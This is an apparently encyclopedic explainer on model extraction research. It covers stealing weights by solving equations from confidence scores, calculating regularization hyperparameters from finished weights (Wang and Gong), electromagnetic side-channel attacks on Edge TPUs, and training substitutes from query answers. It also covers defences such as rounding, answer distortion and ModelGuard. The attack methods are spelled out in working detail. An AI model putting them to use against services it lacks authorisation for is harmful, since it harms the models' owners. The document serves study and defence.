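# Model extraction and hyperparameter stealing at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

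## What can be stolen from a model, and how theft is measured

Model extraction is the recovery of a machine-learning model's behaviour, weights or training settings by someone without authorised access to them. Training-data extraction, by contrast, targets the examples a model learned from. The target of model extraction is typically a model that a company has trained, keeps on its own servers and charges customers to query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, identify the service's public interface as the weakness, because an attacker can send queries like any other customer and build a copy from the replies.

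The earliest work on model theft that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber found in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2023) dates from 2005, and most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards. Most of it concerns stealing a model's behaviour or weights. Wang and Gong's *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) instead targets the settings used to train the model. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (from here on, the Symposium), a computer-security conference held every year since 1980 and distinct from the European symposium of similar name.

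### Training and the price of its settings

A model of the kind at issue here is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. Training chooses the weights by minimising an objective, which for many common algorithms has the form

objective(w) = loss(data, w) + λ × R(w)

The loss measures how badly the weights w fit the training examples. In regression, it is often the sum of squared errors. The regularization term R(w) grows with the size of the weights. It is the sum of their squares in L2 regularization and the sum of their absolute values in L1. This term is meant to prevent overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training examples and then does poorly on new ones. The regularization strength λ balances the two terms. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before or around training.

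A simple example of what λ does is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight w, trained on one example with input 1 and correct output 2. With L2 regularization, training minimizes (2 − w)² + λw², which gives w = 2/(1 + λ). The weight is 2 at λ = 0, where the fit is perfect, 1 at λ = 1, and 0.5 at λ = 3. The training loss is always lowest at λ = 0, so a developer needs data the model has not trained on to choose λ.

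Developers usually choose the hyperparameter λ by K-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into K folds. For each candidate λ, they train on K − 1 folds and test on the one left out, repeat this until every fold has been left out once, and average the K scores. They then keep the candidate with the best average. Even seven candidates and five folds require 35 training runs, whereas someone who already knew λ would need one.

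Oliynyk and colleagues describe two modes of training at Amazon and Microsoft Azure. Customers can supply the settings themselves, or pay more for the server to search for good values, which it does not disclose. This search costs far more for large language models. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained 3,700 language models, using nearly one million hours of Nvidia H800 time, to find a rule for setting two other hyperparameters, the learning rate (the step size in training) and the batch size (how much data goes into each step). The rule is public, which seems to be unusual. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, reviewed other public reports and found only one with an explicit formula for the best learning rate.

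### Settings, behaviour and weights

An attacker can steal a model's settings, its behaviour or its weights. The settings include λ, the learning rate and the architecture, such as the number and type of a network's layers. The behaviour is the answers the model gives to its inputs. To copy it, an attacker trains a substitute model on those answers, which is also how distillation campaigns against commercial language models work.

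Anyone who steals a model's weights and knows its architecture can run the model and so reproduce its behaviour. Copying the behaviour does not necessarily reveal the weights, because a substitute can behave much like the target with quite different weights. The weights don't include a record of the training settings, although Wang and Gong showed that λ can often be calculated from the weights.

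Authors define "model extraction" differently. Wang and Gong used it only for the theft of parameters and treated their own attack as separate, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines it as cloning a deployed model through repeated queries. A claim that a model "resists extraction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which secret its author tested.

### What the attacker starts with

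Most attackers in the literature can only send queries and see the replies, which vary in detail. A service may return only the chosen class (a hard label), the label with a confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, or the logits, which are the raw numbers from which a model computes its scores. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) list the replies in that order and expect an attacker to do better when the replies contain more information.

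Attackers also differ in the data they hold, which may be the target's own training data, similar data, unrelated data or none. Having the training data is plausible in Wang and Gong's scenario, where the attacker is the customer who uploaded it.

Some customers can also download the trained weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five services, of which BigML and PredictionIO allowed downloads, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft allowed only queries. A customer who has the weights can reproduce the model's behaviour but may still not know the hyperparameters used to train it.

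Finally, an attacker may have access to the hardware that runs the model, through a program on the same machine or a probe near the chip. Timing, memory behaviour, power use and electromagnetic signals can vary with the computation, so each can serve as a side channel. Hiding the model's confidence scores does not protect against an attacker who relies on these signals instead.

### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

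The attack by Tramèr and colleagues shows how much a confidence score can give away. Logistic regression is a simple classifier for two classes. For an input x with d features it computes w·x + β, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias, and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so only w and β are unknown. Inverting the formula gives

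w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is a linear equation in the unknowns. There are d weights and one bias, so d + 1 independent equations are necessary, and they are also enough. With two features, three queries do it. Suppose the hidden values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
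| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first line from each of the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The queries have to be independent. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) as the third query, the reply would have confirmed w₁ and β without revealing w₂.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on models they had trained themselves to stand in for a victim's. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, one more than the number of features in their widest data set. The copies gave the same label as the target on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices at the time, each theft would have cost under ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features and not on the size of the training set, so a model of this type that was expensive to train is no harder to steal than a cheap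 one.

With more than two classes, or with a neural network, the equations are no longer linear and the attacker has to solve them by numerical optimisation, which can settle on a network that does not exactly match the target. A small network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement on test inputs. If the model returns only a class label, the attacker learns only whether w·x + β is above or below zero, which gives an inequality instead of an equation. The label-only attacks in the same paper still matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

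### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

For a stolen setting or weight, the obvious measure of success is the distance between the stolen value and the true one. Behaviour needs more care, and here most later work follows the definitions of Jagielski and colleagues:

- Accuracy is the probability that the substitute gives the correct label, for examples drawn from the task.
- Fidelity is the probability that the substitute gives the same label as the target, right or wrong, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.
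- Functional equivalence means that the substitute gives the target's output on every possible input.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the thief's motive. A thief who wants a free product needs accuracy and has no use for the target's mistakes. Someone who wants to get past a spam filter needs fidelity, because a copy that makes the same mistakes as the filter can show which spam it will let through.

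Ten test items with two possible labels are enough to pull accuracy and fidelity apart:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Target | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | A | A |
| Substitute | B | B | B | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |

Each model is right on seven of the ten items, so both have 70% accuracy. They agree only on items 4 to 7, so the fidelity is 40%, which is lower than a coin toss would average. In general, two models that are each right on a share a of the items must agree on at least 2a − 1 of them. At 95% accuracy, that minimum is 90%. High fidelity to a very accurate target is therefore weak evidence that the substitute has copied the target's errors.

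In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked an image classifier that was 93.61% accurate, using 45,000 queries and the same kind of data as the target's. With the help of weights pre-trained on other images, the substitute reached 96.67% accuracy, higher than the target's. Its fidelity was 93.50%. It reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of the wrong ones. Oliynyk et al. conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. This is a fair description of the trend, but the limit is not strict, since one of their substitutes reached 91.95% fidelity to a target with 91.76% accuracy.

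Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's exact training set and settings, so that only the random choices made during training differed. The copy agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures of clothing, 67.1% of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors), and 60.2% of random inputs.

Functional equivalence is a stricter standard than any such percentage, but it does not require identical weights. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. Queries cannot distinguish the two versions, so an attacker can at best recover one of a family of equivalent networks. Jagielski and colleagues showed that even this can be infeasible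 by constructing networks that output zero except in a tiny region of the input space. For 8-bit inputs, a hidden layer of nine neurons can force an attacker to make on the order of 256³ queries, about 17 million, to find the region. Any efficient attack of this type therefore has to assume that its target is not built this way, and a perfect score on a test set cannot establish equivalence.

Older papers use other terms for what is now called fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues called it "extraction accuracy", and others have called it "agreement" or "similarity".

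### When two attacks can be compared

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, went through 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows. Four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and a substitute with the same architecture as the target or a different one make 24 situations. The fullest contained at most 11 papers, and a quarter contained none. Since the authors hold that a comparison is fair only within one situation, few of the published numbers can be set side by side. On their account a claim should state:

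- what data the attacker had, and whether it overlapped with the target's;
- which outputs the target returned;
- whether the attacker knew the target's architecture;
- whether the target, the substitute or any helper model started from pre-trained weights (for the target, only 7 of the 47 papers mentioned this);
- the query budget, ideally with the queries spent on validation;
- the target's own accuracy, without which the substitute's means little;
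- both accuracy and fidelity, on the same unmodified test set.

*Attackers Can Do Better* suggests how much two of these items can change a result. Oliynyk and colleagues kept the target, the substitute's architecture and the budget of 45,000 queries fixed and changed only the data. Fidelity was 95.44% with the target's own kind of images, 91.76% with related ones and 74.00% with artificially generated ones. An attacker who also tested on generated images would have measured 97.50% in the last case and badly overestimated the copy's performance on real photographs.

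The checklist comes from one branch of the field. Its authors expect it to transfer to other tasks, but they left side-channel attacks out because the attacker's position differs too much.

### Where the work appears

Conferences tend to publish different kinds of extraction research, with many exceptions. USENIX Security, another large computer-security conference, has favoured attacks on deployed or realistic systems, including papers by Tramèr and colleagues in 2016 and Jagielski and colleagues in 2020, and a side-channel attack on a microprocessor in 2019. The Symposium has also published work on hardware leaks and defences, but it stands out for Wang and Gong's paper on stealing training settings. Cryptanalytic extraction, which treats a network like a cipher and recovers its weights from chosen queries, has tended to appear at cryptography conferences such as CRYPTO. Machine-learning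 and computer-vision conferences, among them ICML, ICLR and CVPR, have leaned towards substitute models and the data needed to train them. The paper by Jagielski and colleagues spans these categories, since it contains both a substitute-training attack and a direct recovery of weights.

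## Calculating a training hyperparameter from the finished model

The customer in Wang and Gong's scenario has the training data and wants the λ that the service chose but did not disclose. To calculate it, the customer also needs to know the algorithm (here, the exact objective that training minimizes) and the finished weights. If the service does not release the weights, the customer first solves for them, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression.

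### Working back from the minimum

Training moves the weights towards a minimum of the objective. At a minimum of a smooth function, the slope in every direction is zero. The gradient lists the slopes with respect to each weight in turn, so all its entries are zero there. Because the objective is the loss plus λ times the regularization term, this condition reads

b + λa = 0

where b is the gradient of the loss and a is the gradient of the regularization term, both at the finished weights. An attacker who has the data, the objective and the weights can compute a and b, which leaves λ as the only unknown.

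There is one equation per weight, so a model with 500 weights gives 500 equations for a single number. At an exact minimum they all have the same solution. Training software usually stops slightly short of the minimum, and the solutions then differ a little. Wang and Gong take the λ that makes the squared length of b + λa as small as possible, which is the standard least-squares method:

λ̂ = −(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀb

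Here aᵀb is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and b, aᵀa is the sum of the squares of a's entries, and the hat marks an estimate.

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with L2 regularization, minimizes

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where xᵢ is the i-th training example and yᵢ its correct output. The slope with respect to wⱼ is 2 Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ) + 2λwⱼ. Setting it to zero and dividing by two gives

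bⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ) and aⱼ = wⱼ

The vector a lists the model's weights. Each entry of b corresponds to one feature and is the sum, over all training examples, of the model's error on the example times the example's value for that feature.

Three training points are enough to try this out. With λ = 1, ridge regression on the points below learns the weights (1.125, 1.625).

| Point | Target | Prediction | Error |
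|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1.625 | −0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2.75 | −1.25 |

The first feature is 1 for the first and third points, so b₁ = 0.125 − 1.25 = −1.125. Similarly, b₂ = −0.375 − 1.25 = −1.625. Since b = −w, the estimate is exactly 1.

If the service rounds the weights to (1.1, 1.6) before releasing them, the errors become 0.1, −0.4 and −1.3, so b = (−1.2, −1.7). The first equation alone gives λ ≈ 1.09, and the second alone gives λ ≈ 1.06. Least squares gives 4.04/3.77, or about 1.07, which is 7% too high.

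### Objectives with kinks, kernels or two penalties

Under L1, the penalty on a single weight is |w|. Its slope is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, but is undefined at zero, where the function has a kink. Wang and Gong therefore drop the equations for zero weights and use the rest, in which every entry of a is 1 or −1. L1 typically sets many weights to exactly zero, so this removes many equations. If λ is large enough, all the weights are zero and the attacker has no equations left. For LASSO, which is linear regression with L1, this happens at λ = 12 on the three points above.

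Support vector machines, a family of classifiers, can have a kink in the loss instead. The regular hinge loss is zero for training examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, and it rises linearly for the others. Wang and Gong leave out any example exactly where the two parts meet. These examples help determine the weights at the minimum, so for this loss the estimate is only approximate even after perfect training.

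Kernel methods fit curved relationships by giving each training example a coefficient. The same derivation works with these coefficients in place of the weights, and gives the attacker one equation per training example. An objective can also contain two penalties, as in Elastic Net, which uses L1 and L2, each with its own λ. The vector a then becomes a matrix with two columns, and least squares returns both values of λ at once.

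### How accurate the estimate is

Wang and Gong proved two theorems about the estimate. The first is that λ̂ = λ whenever the weights are an exact minimum. The proof takes one line, since b = −λa at the minimum and substituting this into the formula leaves λ. The second theorem covers weights w that miss the nearest minimum w* by a small amount Δw:

λ̂ − λ = Δwᵀ∇λ̂(w*) + O(‖Δw‖²)

The gradient ∇λ̂ measures how fast the estimate changes with the weights. The last term shrinks with the square of the deviation, so when the deviation is small, halving it roughly halves the error. For ridge regression, ∇λ̂ is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ / ‖w‖², which in the example is −(5, 6)/3.906. Rounding lowered each weight by 0.025, so the predicted error is 0.070. The actual error was 0.072.

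The experiments used six public datasets, three for regression and three for classification, with 100 to 45,210 examples and 4 to 529 features. For each algorithm, Wang and Gong trained models at seven values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 and compared the estimates with the true values. The relative error, |λ̂ − λ|/λ, stayed below 10⁻⁴ for the regression algorithms. Ridge regression and its kernel version gave the most accurate estimates because a formula gives their minimum directly, while the other algorithms approach the minimum in steps. The attack also worked on logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks with one hidden layer. It remained accurate when the attacker first had to extract the weights through queries.

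### The cost test on Amazon Machine Learning

A customer has little use for λ after paying for the search that found it. Wang and Gong therefore proposed "Train-Steal-Retrain", in which the customer pays for a smaller search. The customer uploads a small random sample of the data, lets the service search for λ on it, and calculates λ from the resulting model. The customer then pays for one training run on all the data with λ fixed at that value.

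"Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning" tests this on Amazon Machine Learning, using half of 45,210 bank records for training and half for testing. The model was a logistic regression with L2 regularization, and SigOpt, a separate tuning service for Amazon's platform, searched for λ. Amazon did not disclose the weights, so the researchers extracted them with 200 queries, which cost two cents in total. They compared the result with a full search on all the training data and with a cheaper alternative, in which the customer both tunes λ and trains the model on a 15% sample.

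| Method | Data for the search | Data for the final model | Cost | Relative accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 100% | 100% | $1.02 | (baseline) |
| Subsampling | 15% | 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Train-Steal-Retrain | 3% | 100% | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The last column is the difference in accuracy from full training, divided by the accuracy of full training. The figures describe the service and its prices in 2017. In simulations of such a service, the saving grew with the size of the dataset, because the cost of the search rises more than proportionally with the amount of data.

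Most of the saving comes from searching on a small sample, and the customer needs the attack only because the service hides the λ it finds. The method works only if a small sample is enough to find a good λ but not to train a good model, and if the customer cannot run the search on their own computers. Wang and Gong name all three conditions and say that the two about the sample vary by dataset.

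### Rounding the weights as a defence

Since the error grows with the deviation from the minimum, a service can try to protect λ by releasing less exact weights. Wang and Gong rounded the weights to between one and five decimals. Even rounding to one decimal changed the models' test performance by less than 2%. But rounding did little to protect λ for LASSO, which they still recovered with a relative error of around 10⁻³ or less.

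Rounding protected L2 regularization better than L1. On one dataset, rounding to one decimal multiplied the relative error of the estimate by 10¹¹ for ridge regression, which uses L2, and by 10² for LASSO, which uses L1. These factors exaggerate the difference because the estimate for ridge regression was almost exact before rounding, but L2 was also better protected in logistic regression.

The reason is the formula for ∇λ̂, which divides by the sum of the squared weights under L2 and by the number of nonzero weights under L1. If the weights are well below 1, the sum of their squares is much smaller than their number, so the same rounding error changes the estimate more under L2. Wang and Gong observe that L2 weights are often small and recommend L2 on security grounds.

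The ranking can reverse when the weights are larger. On the three points above, LASSO with λ = 1 learns weights of about (1.17, 2.17). Rounding these to (1.2, 2.2) gives an estimate of 0.8 for λ, an error of 20%, compared with 7% for ridge regression. The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. Measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres, for example, makes its weight a thousand times larger. The advice to prefer L2 therefore holds for data scaled like the paper's, but not in general.

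The effect of rounding also depended on the loss function. On another dataset, rounding to one decimal place multiplied the error by 10⁵ for logistic regression and 10⁶ for a support vector machine with squared hinge loss, but only 10² for one with regular hinge loss.

A large error in the estimate of λ may not protect the service's revenue, because many models perform almost equally well over a range of λ. Wang and Gong repeated a simulated Train-Steal-Retrain attack against a support vector machine with the squared hinge loss, one of the objectives that rounding protects best. Without rounding, the customer could match full training with a 1% sample and about one-fifteenth of the computation. With weights rounded to one decimal, the customer needed a 10% sample and about one-sixth of the computation, so the attack was less profitable but still worked. Rounding also has to apply to the model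 that answers queries, because a customer can solve for the exact weights from the confidence scores if the service rounds only the downloadable copy.

They suggested adding random noise to the objective as another defence, but did not test it.

### Where the calculation stops working

The attacker needs the training data to compute b and has to know the objective in detail. If a service minimizes the average loss per example and the attacker assumes it minimizes the sum, the estimate is too large by a factor equal to the number of examples. If the attacker doesn't know the algorithm at all, the problem may have no unique answer. Wang and Gong point out that logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine with another could produce the same weights from the same data.

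The method recovers only the numbers that multiply regularization terms in the objective, so it can't recover the learning rate, the batch size or the number of layers. Wang and Gong also noted that deep image networks of the time relied on dropout (switching off random neurons during training) instead of L1 or L2 regularization.

The greatest obstacle for large networks is the assumption that training ends near a minimum. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured gradients over the full training data. The gradients shrank during training on the small image dataset CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. They hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose for a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, although both models were still improving. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) reports that the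 gradient of a language model with 120 million weights more than doubled towards the end of a training run.

Many of these networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the output of the layer before them. Doubling all the weights of that earlier layer leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no slope in the direction of the weights. In the notation above, wᵀb = 0. With L2, a is proportional to w, so the formula returns λ̂ = 0 whatever the true value. Such an objective also has no ordinary minimum, because shrinking the layer's weights always lowers the penalty without raising the loss. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes this as common in neural networks.

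The weights may still contain information about λ. For normalized layers under plain gradient descent, Defazio finds that the ratio of the gradient's length to the weights' length settles near √(2λ/γ), where γ is the learning rate. An attacker could in principle solve this for λ, but would need to know γ. The relation also weakens near the end of training, when developers usually reduce γ towards zero.

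### Inferring other settings

Wang and Gong used "hyperparameter" for the number that balances the loss against regularization. Other authors apply it to the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), the batch size or the dimensions of each layer, so two papers on "hyperparameter stealing" may target entirely different settings. No equation gives these other settings, so most attacks on them learn from examples. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), an early example, the attacker trains many networks with known settings, sends them all the same queries, and trains another model to predict the settings from the answers. This can work even when the target returns only labels. The attacker originally had to train these networks on the target's own training data, a requirement that *DREAM* (2024) aimed to remove.

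An attacker who holds the weights can train a classifier to predict hyperparameters directly from them. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) did this with a large collection of image networks to find where in the weights training settings leave traces. According to *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), earlier research found that even simple statistics of the weights predict hyperparameters well. This approach doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, so it may apply to networks on which the gradient method fails.

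An attacker can sometimes infer hyperparameters from a published figure. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, presented at USENIX Security, using loss curves and t-SNE plots, which often appear in papers and blog posts. A t-SNE plot is a scatter plot that places examples close together if the network represents them similarly. For each dataset, they trained 2,250 networks with varied settings, then trained an image classifier to predict the settings from the networks' plots. On CIFAR-10, the classifier identified the architecture from a t-SNE plot 77.1% of the time, with six candidates, and 92.8% of the time when the attacker already knew the other settings. It chose correctly between two optimizers in 96.1% of cases and among four batch sizes in 60.5%, where guessing would give 50% and 25%.

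The attack sends no queries, so the owner has nothing to monitor. It requires data similar to the target's and a list of candidates that includes the correct one. Zhang and colleagues reduced its accuracy by adding noise to the plotted points or smoothing the loss curves, but an attacker who adapted to these changes recovered some of the lost accuracy.

In *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-Parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their attack, HyperInfer, generates situations in which agents trained with different settings are likely to act differently, then infers the settings from the actions. Its accuracy exceeded 90% in some cases, such as agents trained with the common algorithm PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart. This standard toy problem is much simpler than the power grids and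 traffic systems the authors cite as reasons for concern.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered hyperparameters from Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs trained networks on small devices. They use "hyperparameter" to mean a property of a layer, such as its type, number of nodes, filter size or activation function. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink from a development board, held a probe over the chip and recorded its electromagnetic signals while it ran a network.

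The attack then proceeds one layer at a time. The attacker runs candidate layers on the same chip, records a signal for each and picks the candidate whose signal best matches the target's. Each layer has 5,530 possible configurations, which take about three hours to test. Across 18 published vision networks, the average accuracy was 99.91%, and the attack made no errors on 14 of them. A typical mistake was reading a layer of 965 nodes as 963. At three hours per layer, the smallest of these networks, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, about a month.

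Unlike Wang and Gong's attacker, this one doesn't need the training data, the algorithm or the network's outputs. The attacker must, however, have physical access to the device and be able to run other models on it. The accuracy figure assumes that the attacker correctly guesses which earlier layers feed into the points where branches of a network join. Kurian and colleagues suggest hiding the signal by inserting dummy operations or changing the order in which the chip runs the layers, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs. The attack does not recover the weights, so an attacker who wants a working copy still has to extract them separately or train the recovered architecture from scratch.

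## Copying what a model does from its answers

An attacker who wants a working copy of a model can do without its settings and its weights. The attacker collects inputs, sends them to the service and trains a substitute model to give the same answers. In symbols, the substitute's weights w minimize

Σᵢ L(f_s(xᵢ; w), f_t(xᵢ))

where f_t(xᵢ) is the target's answer to the i-th query, f_s is the substitute's, and L measures how far apart they are. This is ordinary training, except that the target supplies the labels. The last step is to measure accuracy and fidelity on inputs that the attacker kept out of the training.

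The substitute's accuracy depends heavily on which inputs the attacker sends. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, compared two attackers on several image classifiers. One sent 50,000 photographs from a public collection, and the other generated queries from only 1,000 photographs. Against a classifier of 200 bird species that was 82.19% accurate, the first attacker's substitute reached 71.28% accuracy and the second's 28.48%. Real photographs can also work poorly. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, attacked an 81.82% accurate model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The substitute reached 76.29% accuracy with queries from one unrelated collection and 22.51% with queries from another.

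Detailed answers help an attacker more on some tasks than on others. When Tang and colleagues returned only hard labels, the bird substitute fell from 71.28% to 49.10%, but a CIFAR-10 substitute fell only from 87.32% to 83.51%. A likely reason is that the scores show which species resemble each other, while CIFAR-10's ten very different classes have fewer resemblances to learn. An attacker can recover some of the loss by sending several altered versions of each photograph and averaging the labels, which raised the bird substitute to 53.33%.

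### Stealing a graph neural network

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node using the node's features and those of its neighbours. In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which appeared at the Symposium in 2022, Shen, He and colleagues attacked networks that accept nodes that were not in their training data. The attacker sends a graph and receives one of three answers for each node: the class scores, an embedding (a list of numbers representing the node), or a position on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot.

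The attacker may have the nodes of a graph but not its edges, such as user profiles from a social network without the connections between them. The target model can't compute anything without edges, so the attacker has to make some up. The attack first joins each node to others with similar features. It then adjusts the edges while training a small network on the graph, so that the nodes become easy to classify without too many edges. The attacker does all this on their own computer before sending the first query.

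On Pubmed, a network of 19,717 papers in three classes, one target had an accuracy of 92.4%. The substitutes did as follows:

| Answer returned | Accuracy, true edges | Fidelity, true edges | Accuracy, made-up edges | Fidelity, made-up edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 87.5% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Embedding | 87.7% | 90.6% | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| t-SNE position | 82.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% | 86.2% |

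The attacker lost no accuracy here by not knowing the edges. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because real edges can be noisy or incomplete, whereas the attack tunes its own edges to the task. This tuning is necessary: on another citation network, substitutes trained on embeddings reached 87.9% accuracy with tuned edges, 73.7% when the attacker only joined similar nodes, and 41.1% with random edges. The t-SNE attack was much weaker on some data, such as a network of Amazon products, where its substitute reached 69.1% accuracy compared with the target's 95.3%.

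These figures overstate how much the attacker learned from the target, because Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker already has class labels for the queried nodes. The attack uses these labels to tune the edges and to train the last stage of the substitute. An earlier attack on Pubmed, which never queried its target, reached 79.9% accuracy and 81.8% fidelity. The comparison is rough, since the earlier attack used more training data and a different kind of target, but it suggests that the queries added about eight percentage points to each measure. In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) later achieved higher accuracy and fidelity with fewer queries.

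### Distorting the answers

A service can try to disrupt the substitute's training by returning false scores. It usually leaves the top class unchanged, so customers who only want a label notice nothing. One defence, called MAD, picks the false scores that disrupt the training most. In tests by Tang and colleagues, it cut the accuracy of a substitute for an object classifier from 83.00% to 66.20%.

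*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023), presented at the Symposium, describes an attack on defences that distort a model's answers. The attacker first identifies the kind of distortion the service uses, then tries to reverse it. To learn how, the attacker trains small models and applies the same kind of distortion to their answers. The resulting pairs of clean and distorted scores are used to train a further model to recover the clean scores from the distorted ones. The attacker then uses this model to repair the target's answers and trains the substitute on them as usual.

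When Tang and colleagues tested D-DAE against MAD, D-DAE raised the object substitute's score from 66.20% to 80.16% and the bird substitute's from 49.90% to 60.94%. On CIFAR-10, where MAD had done little damage, the gain was about one point. But D-DAE lowered the bird substitute's score from 52.09% to 39.09% against another defence, which gives misleading answers only to inputs that look unrelated to the target's task.

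*ModelGuard*, a USENIX Security paper co-written by Neil Gong, who also co-wrote the hyperparameter paper, defends against attacks of this kind. Its stronger version gives the same answer to many different inputs, so an attacker cannot work back from an answer to the true scores. For each top-scoring class, the service keeps a list of past answers. It compares each new answer with the list and returns the first past answer that is close enough, adding the new one only if none is. Suppose the list holds (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model now computes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The scores differ by 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 in total. If the limit is 1.0, the customer receives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) again. Returning the first match guarantees that a repeated query always gets the same reply. If the service picked the closest answer instead, a reply could change as the list grew, and the change would reveal something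 about the true scores.

Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how well any attacker can undo a distortion. For N queries and C classes, with Y the true scores, Ŷ the returned ones and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction,

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y|Ŷ) / NC)

The term h(Y|Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the true scores that remains after the attacker sees the returned ones. The more uncertainty the defence preserves, the larger the attacker's average error must be.

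They also built an attack stronger than D-DAE. The attacker knows the defence, applies it to many possible true answers, and averages the ones that produce the reply received. The table gives the substitute's accuracy under the most successful attack they tried.

| Target's task | Target | No defence | MAD | Hard labels only | ModelGuard, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.67% | 83.00% | 82.80% | 75.81% | 75.17% |
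| 200 bird species | 82.19% | 71.28% | 71.16% | 53.33% | 55.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 65.25% | 61.19% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 87.20% | 86.16% | 85.36% |

MAD offers almost no protection against an attacker this well informed. To save computation, the researchers drew the possible answers from those near the true one, which a real attacker wouldn't know, so this attacker's column is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. ModelGuard still works against this attacker, but protects the target about as well as withholding the scores. Its advantage is that honest customers still receive roughly correct scores. On CIFAR-10, neither ModelGuard nor withholding the scores lowers the copy's accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

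### Watching the queries

A service can look for suspicious customers instead of altering its answers. Tang and colleagues argue that this works only if a thief's queries differ from other customers', and that tracking each customer separately misses thieves who split their queries among several accounts.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves a formal version of the first objection for defences that judge customers by the distribution of their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops customers who are reverse engineering the model. For models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound, provided that learning parity with noise is hard. This is a standard assumption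 in cryptography that finding a hidden rule about sums of bits takes very long when some of the examples are wrong.

The proof constructs attacks, with queries chosen in advance, that get past every defence of this type. Watching queries may still help in practice, since a real thief may be careless or use a cruder method. The theorem also does not cover evidence other than the queries, such as who pays for an account.

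### Proving that a copy is a copy

A service that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A common idea is to train the target to give a secret wrong answer to certain odd inputs, such as calling any picture with a particular logo a bird. The owner can then try those inputs on a suspect model. This tends to fail against extraction because the thief never sends a picture with the logo, so the substitute never learns the secret answer.

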